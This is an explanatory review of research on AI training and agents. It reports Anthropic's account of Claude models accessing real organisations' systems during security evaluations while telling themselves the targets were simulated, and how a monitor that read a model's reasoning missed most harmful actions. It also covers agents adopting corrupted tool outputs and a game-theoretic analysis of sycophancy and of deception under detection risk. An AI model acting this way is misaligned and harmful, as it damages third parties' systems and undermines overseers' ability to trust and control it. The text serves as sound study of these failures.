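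People can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. Many would probably group a dolphin with a shark and leave out a cow, although the dolphin is more closely related to the cow. Training a model on that choice would make it agree more with people but make it less suitable for sorting animals by ancestry. A radiologist and a layperson might also disagree about which two scans are alike, and averaging thousands of laypeople's choices would not recover the radiologist's view. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable.

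### Ratings and questions as training targets

Human judgements can also serve as targets for a model's outputs. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models*, studied how a language model relates words to bodily experience. In a public dataset, people had rated thousands of English words from 0 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as how strongly they experience an apple by seeing it or by using their hands. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of data:

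| Training data | Examples | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| English ratings | 25,938 | A number for one word on one of 11 dimensions |
| Dutch ratings | 14,148 | A number for one word on one of six senses |
| Questions about perception | 800 | The letter of the right answer |

They then asked each copy to rate 1,572 new words. They calculated how much the ratings differed between every pair of words and correlated these differences with those in people's ratings. For English words, the correlation was 0.192 before training, 0.724 after training on English ratings and 0.577 after training on Dutch ones. The Dutch training covered only the senses, but it also raised the correlation for bodily actions from 0.105 to 0.345.

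Training on questions had much less effect. The correlation for actions rose only to 0.140, and on 5 of the 11 dimensions the ratings were no better than before. The question-trained copy also rated largely the same words well or badly as the original model had, with a correlation of 0.656 between the two models' accuracy on each word. For the copy trained on English ratings, this correlation was close to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings reorganised the model's representations, whereas training on questions mostly reinforced the existing ones.

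The researchers had no access to activations, so "representation" here refers to the model's own ratings. The results show that the model's answers changed consistently across words and languages, but not how its internal representations changed. The comparison also favours training on ratings, because that training used the same format as the test and had 32 times as many English examples. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of data and test both copies of the model on a third kind of task.

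The two targets probably still teach different things. The 11 ratings for "apple" specify how the word compares with every other rated word, so a model must get those comparisons roughly right to match them. A multiple-choice question about which object feels roughest needs only one comparison, and the model may have already learned the answer from text. In that case, it can learn to give the right letter without changing how it would rate anything. Both kinds of training are output-level feedback, so any difference between them comes from the targets' content and number, not from where developers apply the loss.

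AligNet's control provides stronger evidence that the content of the training signal matters. The control and AligNet students were trained with the same kind of loss on the same final vectors, and their teachers differed only in whether they had been fitted to human choices. DINOv2's coarse agreement with people fell by 8 points with the control teacher and rose by 11 with the fitted one. Training a representation directly can therefore make it less like human judgement if the target is wrong. Neither study applied the same human judgements to a model's answers in one run and to its activations in another, so the studies don't measure how much it matters where the loss is applied.

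## Agents acting on a false picture of their situation

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Unlike an image model, which is given the picture it has to judge, the agent has to work out its situation from its instructions and from what the tools return. It may need to know whether a server is real, whether it is allowed to use that server, or whether a search result is accurate. If it gets one of these facts wrong, it can do a lot of harm even while performing its task well.

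### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The prompts also set no limits on where to search.

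The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued, in some runs because it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and noted that its plan would then be unacceptable. It persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which it took as proof of staging. An unreleased research model treated everything as simulated for most of its run, then recognised a real target and stopped. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had misled the models and their conclusions were arguably reasonable.

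In September, Anthropic revised this judgement, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its later assessment identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even if that could cause harm. It also reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work.

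To find out what caused the behaviour, the researchers restarted three of the models at chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence available to them and observed what they did next.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What stopped it in restarted runs | What did not reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An unambiguous statement that the host was real | Weaker signs that the host was real |
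| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | The company's real name |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access | A record showing that the company was real |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested | Not tested |

### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

The researchers showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had labelled only 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed the question for the rest.

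The gap overstates the bias somewhat, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A model that trusts such a prompt should need more evidence. In terms of odds, the rule for updating is

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{real})}{P(e\mid\text{simulated})}.$$

Suppose the prompt leaves a 1% chance that the systems are real, and a tool result $e$ is 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The odds that the systems are real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 17%. A second independent result of the same strength raises the probability to 80%. Designers of security exercises imitate real systems, so a realistic detail may be much weaker evidence than this example assumes. But evidence that favours a real system should still make a model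 less confident that it is in a simulation.

By contrast, when the researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to its plan, but in close to 0% by the time it carried out the most harmful step. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27%, compared with 13%).

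Changing the evidence affected the model's statements more than its actions. At one decision point, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of runs. Adding signs that the system was real raised that to about 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. When a line explicitly said the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

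The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. When the researchers added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The model could evidently apply the rule, but a few steps of continued work weakened the rule's effect.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

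The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy of the model labelled 66% as real. In later questioning, the research model always conceded at least some bias.

In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that this model eventually stopped on its own. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, so the evidence did have a small effect. The model also abandoned the task in every run when given a permitted way to do so soon after its original target had gone offline. Some of its persistence therefore came from having no permitted way to stop.

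Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was authorised to act. Asked whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. Adding a business record that confirmed the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the system (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A banner on the system saying that access was forbidden lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. An operator's note reduced the rate to zero. More accurate perception of the company would therefore not have helped this model.

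### What Anthropic found in the activations

The researchers also looked for signs that Mythos 5 represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, and a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. At 44 of the 234 steps (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions contained a claim that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. Activations associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

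Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive. The autoencoders can produce made-up content, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe a text in which the model argues that it can continue. It would help to know how often the same tool outputs "real" when a model is actually in a simulation.

If Mythos 5 represented the systems as real, its behaviour would be at least partly a readout failure, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The separate copies show that a Mythos 5 model can interpret the tool results correctly, but not that the model in the incident did so. The restarted runs changed the text the model received, and nobody tested whether strengthening a representation of "real" inside the model would make it stop.

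### Why the cause determines the remedy

A simple decision rule shows how the same action can have different causes. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a system is real, $G$ the value it places on finishing the task, and $H$ the weight it gives to harming a real system. It continues if

$$G>pH .$$

An agent given false instructions can have a good reason to assign a low probability $p$ to harm, but if it dismisses later evidence, $p$ stays low after that reason has gone. An indifferent agent gives the harm so little weight $H$ that it continues even when $p$ is 1. If the gain from continuing is $G=1$, an agent with $H=10$ stops once $p$ exceeds 10%, but an agent with $H=1.1$ stops only once $p$ exceeds about 91%.

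If false instructions caused the behaviour, the repair is to close the network, correct the prompt and name the systems in scope. Penalising the model could teach it to refuse legitimate security work. If the model dismisses evidence, correcting the prompt prevents one incident, but the model may fail again when another prompt is misleading. It needs training to make its account of its situation match the evidence, or a check by a copy that has not spent hours on the task. If the model is indifferent to whether a system is real, more accurate perception will not change its behaviour, and training has to target what it does after correctly identifying a system as real.

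Mythos 5 shows signs of both dismissed evidence and recklessness. It continued at the same rate when it mentioned that the target might be real, but stopped when the text left no doubt. This fits a model that gives some weight to harm but stops only when it is nearly certain the target is real. It also fits a model whose estimate of $p$ hardly moved, since a model can mention a possibility without considering it likely.

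Rewarding agents for correctly judging whether a system is real could make them more likely, rather than less, to dismiss evidence that it is. Developers mostly train agents in simulations, where "simulated" is always the right answer. Anthropic suspects that this kind of training already biases its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation. A useful perception reward would need cases in which the agent faces real systems outside the exercise, or questions whose answers vary within a simulation, such as which hosts the task covers.

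### Changes to environments and training

Anthropic has added monitors that stop a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set security requirements for outside partners and added tests that can't be solved within the permitted systems. A monitor can repeat the model's mistake if it sees the model's reasoning. When a monitor was given Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

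The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, its output justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes often involved tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Such justifications became rarer as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. The developers have since repaired or removed many of these tasks.

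The company has also expanded a set of environments that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting this without trying to get around the obstacle. It had early versions when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a checkpoint from the middle of training averaged about 5.2. Training that checkpoint further with more of these environments lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison may not isolate the environments' effect, because the released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

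This is output-level feedback, but it apparently reduced biased reasoning too. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they said the environment was fake. It was fake, so the results don't show how the models would behave on real systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

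### Accepting false results from tools

An agent can also go wrong because a tool returns false information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks that used web search, a second model that summarised documents, or a program that ran code, then corrupted the tools' output. In search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In the code tool's output, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

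On average, the false content reached the final answer in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summaries and 35.5% of calculations. Because trusting a search engine over one's memory is often sensible, especially for recent facts, the researchers separately measured the rates on questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 accepted false results about half the time.

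When two Qwen reasoning models accepted a corrupted calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value appeared there in 73% and 64%. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Six models accepted 40.2% of the corrupted calculations when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool available, but the low rate shows that the models could reject such numbers.

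Yang and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the activations of three open models just after the code tool's first result. The probes separated correct from corrupted results almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B, although the models accepted both kinds. The probes may have detected odd-looking numbers rather than the models' recognition of errors, since a corrupted result could have an unexpected minus sign, and scaling a whole number usually gives it decimals. Testing the probes on wrong results with the right sign and format would help settle this.

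The researchers used steering to test whether the difference could affect behaviour. They subtracted the average activations for correct results from those for corrupted ones, then added the resulting direction to the models' activations as they worked on 100 new problems. This generally made the models accept fewer corrupted results. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-30B also gave more correct answers, without losing accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models' accuracy did not improve as much. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was right.

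After rejecting a wrong number, the model must still find the right one. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B had solved 85% and 83% of such problems without the tool, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the limited gains. The direction may make the model distrust the tool in general without prompting it to recalculate.

### Training models to resist false results

The researchers also trained the same three models on search questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from successful examples, including some in which a model resisted a false result. DPO trained them to prefer answers that resisted a false result over answers that adopted it. GRPO rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false.

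| | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy with correct results (%)** | | | |
| Before training | 92.8 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Fine-tuning with examples of resistance | 90.7 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
| DPO | 91.1 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| GRPO | 92.1 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| **False results adopted (%)** | | | |
| Before training | 83.1 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning with examples of resistance | 78.6 | 78.6 | 71.6 |
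| DPO | 78.4 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.1 |

DPO was the only method that reduced adoption of false results in all three models, by at most 4.7 points. GRPO helped only Qwen. A reward for correct answers gives little guidance on questions where nearly every sampled answer repeats the false result, and it rewards trusting the tool when the results are correct. Instructing models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered average adoption across six models from 75.4% to 70.0% on search and from 40.2% to 30.4% on calculations, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

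These experiments don't show whether output-level training or steering works better, because the researchers trained the models on search but steered them on calculations, where an agent can check the result for itself. A false search result may agree with everything the agent can find, so the activations may not contain the information needed to reject it.

### Acting rationally on a false model of the world

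Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that some faults persist because the agent cannot represent the truth about its environment. Their theory, adapted from economics, describes an agent with a set of possible world models. The agent acts, observes the consequences and adopts whichever model in the set fits them best. It then chooses the action that this model predicts will bring the most reward. If the set doesn't include the true model (misspecification), the agent settles on the closest fit among the models it has.

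In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent fits its beliefs to the experience its action produces, and given those beliefs, the same action seems best again. Berk–Nash rationalisability is broader and also covers actions that an agent keeps returning to without ever settling on one.

In the sycophancy example, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or give an honest correction, and receives approval or disapproval. Agreement really wins approval with probability $p_S$ and honesty with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. It believes that agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a user who likes both. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of its answers, the best-fitting value is

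$$\theta^*=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and the agent prefers agreement whenever $\theta^*$ exceeds 0.5.

Suppose $p_S=0.6$ and $p_H=0.8$, so honesty is the better choice. An agent that always agrees finds $\theta^*=0.6$, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest finds $\theta^*=0.2$ and stays honest. An agent that agrees more than 75% of the time ($\pi>0.75$) will come to prefer agreement.

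| Approval for agreement, $p_S$ | Approval for honesty, $p_H$ | $\theta^*$ if it always agrees | $\theta^*$ if it is always honest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Either habit can persist |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Either habit can persist |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Only honesty persists |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | The agent switches back and forth |

Raising the reward for honesty from 0.8 to 0.95 does not change an agent that always agrees, because it never receives that reward. It helps an agent that sometimes tries honesty, by moving the dividing line from 75% to about 82%. Lowering the approval for agreement below one half removes the sycophantic equilibrium. Rewards can therefore guarantee honesty in this model, but only if $p_H>0.5>p_S$. An agent that knew the true probabilities would choose honesty in all four rows, because it needs only $p_H>p_S$.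 Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

### When punishment works in the deception model

In the theory's account of deception, an agent can be honest for a payoff $V_H$ or deceive, which pays $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if someone catches it. Deception looks worthwhile if the believed chance of being caught is below

$$p_{\text{critical}}=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F}.$$

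With payoffs of 4 for honesty, 10 for successful deception and −10 for being caught, deception has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below 6/20, or 30%. Suppose the true chance is 60%, but the agent can only consider values between 5% and 20%. With experience, its estimate moves to 20%, the closest value available, and it continues to deceive. Better detection makes no difference, because the estimate stays at 20% even if the true chance rises to 90%.

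The paper concludes that deception depends on the agent's possible beliefs rather than on the size of objective penalties. Its formula doesn't support this as a general claim, because it assumes the agent knows the payoffs. If the penalty for being caught is 30 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 15%, and an agent that believes the risk of detection is 20% stops deceiving. It may start again later, because an honest agent collects no evidence about detection and could drift back to believing the risk is 5%. In this example, only a penalty above 110 would rule that out. Punishment can therefore fail or work only temporarily, but the size of the penalty still matters in the model.

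### How far the theory applies

The theory's comparison between a misspecified agent and a correctly informed one mixes two problems, being unable to represent the true approval rates and not knowing them. The informed agent knows both rates, not merely that they could be independent. An agent that can represent every combination of rates but never tries honesty might also underestimate honesty's approval rate and keep agreeing. Getting it to try both actions could then break the habit without changing which beliefs it can represent.

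The theory's account of learning also differs from how developers usually train language models. GRPO, for example, does not require a model to estimate users' preferences and choose accordingly. With approval rates of 0.6 and 0.8, it would on average favour honesty as long as the sampled answers included both kinds. The theory better fits agents that explicitly model their environment and plan with that model.

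Xu and colleagues report that behavioural experiments with six model families, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, reproduced the regions of safe and unsafe behaviour that the theory predicts. They say this definitively rules out the standard equilibrium models. But choices alone cannot establish that the models held the beliefs in question, because a tendency to repeat earlier choices could also keep a model making bad choices. A stronger test would be to look for something like $\theta$ in the activations, change it, and check whether the model's choices shift at the predicted threshold.

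The proposed remedy is to design the agent's beliefs so that no possible world model justifies the unsafe action. For the approval example, this could mean letting the agent represent agreement and honesty separately. How the remedy would apply to Mythos 5 is less clear, because Mythos 5 could represent the true situation and had briefly described it in its reasoning. The theory assumes that an agent adopts the explanation that best fits its experience, but Mythos 5 kept one that fitted increasingly badly.
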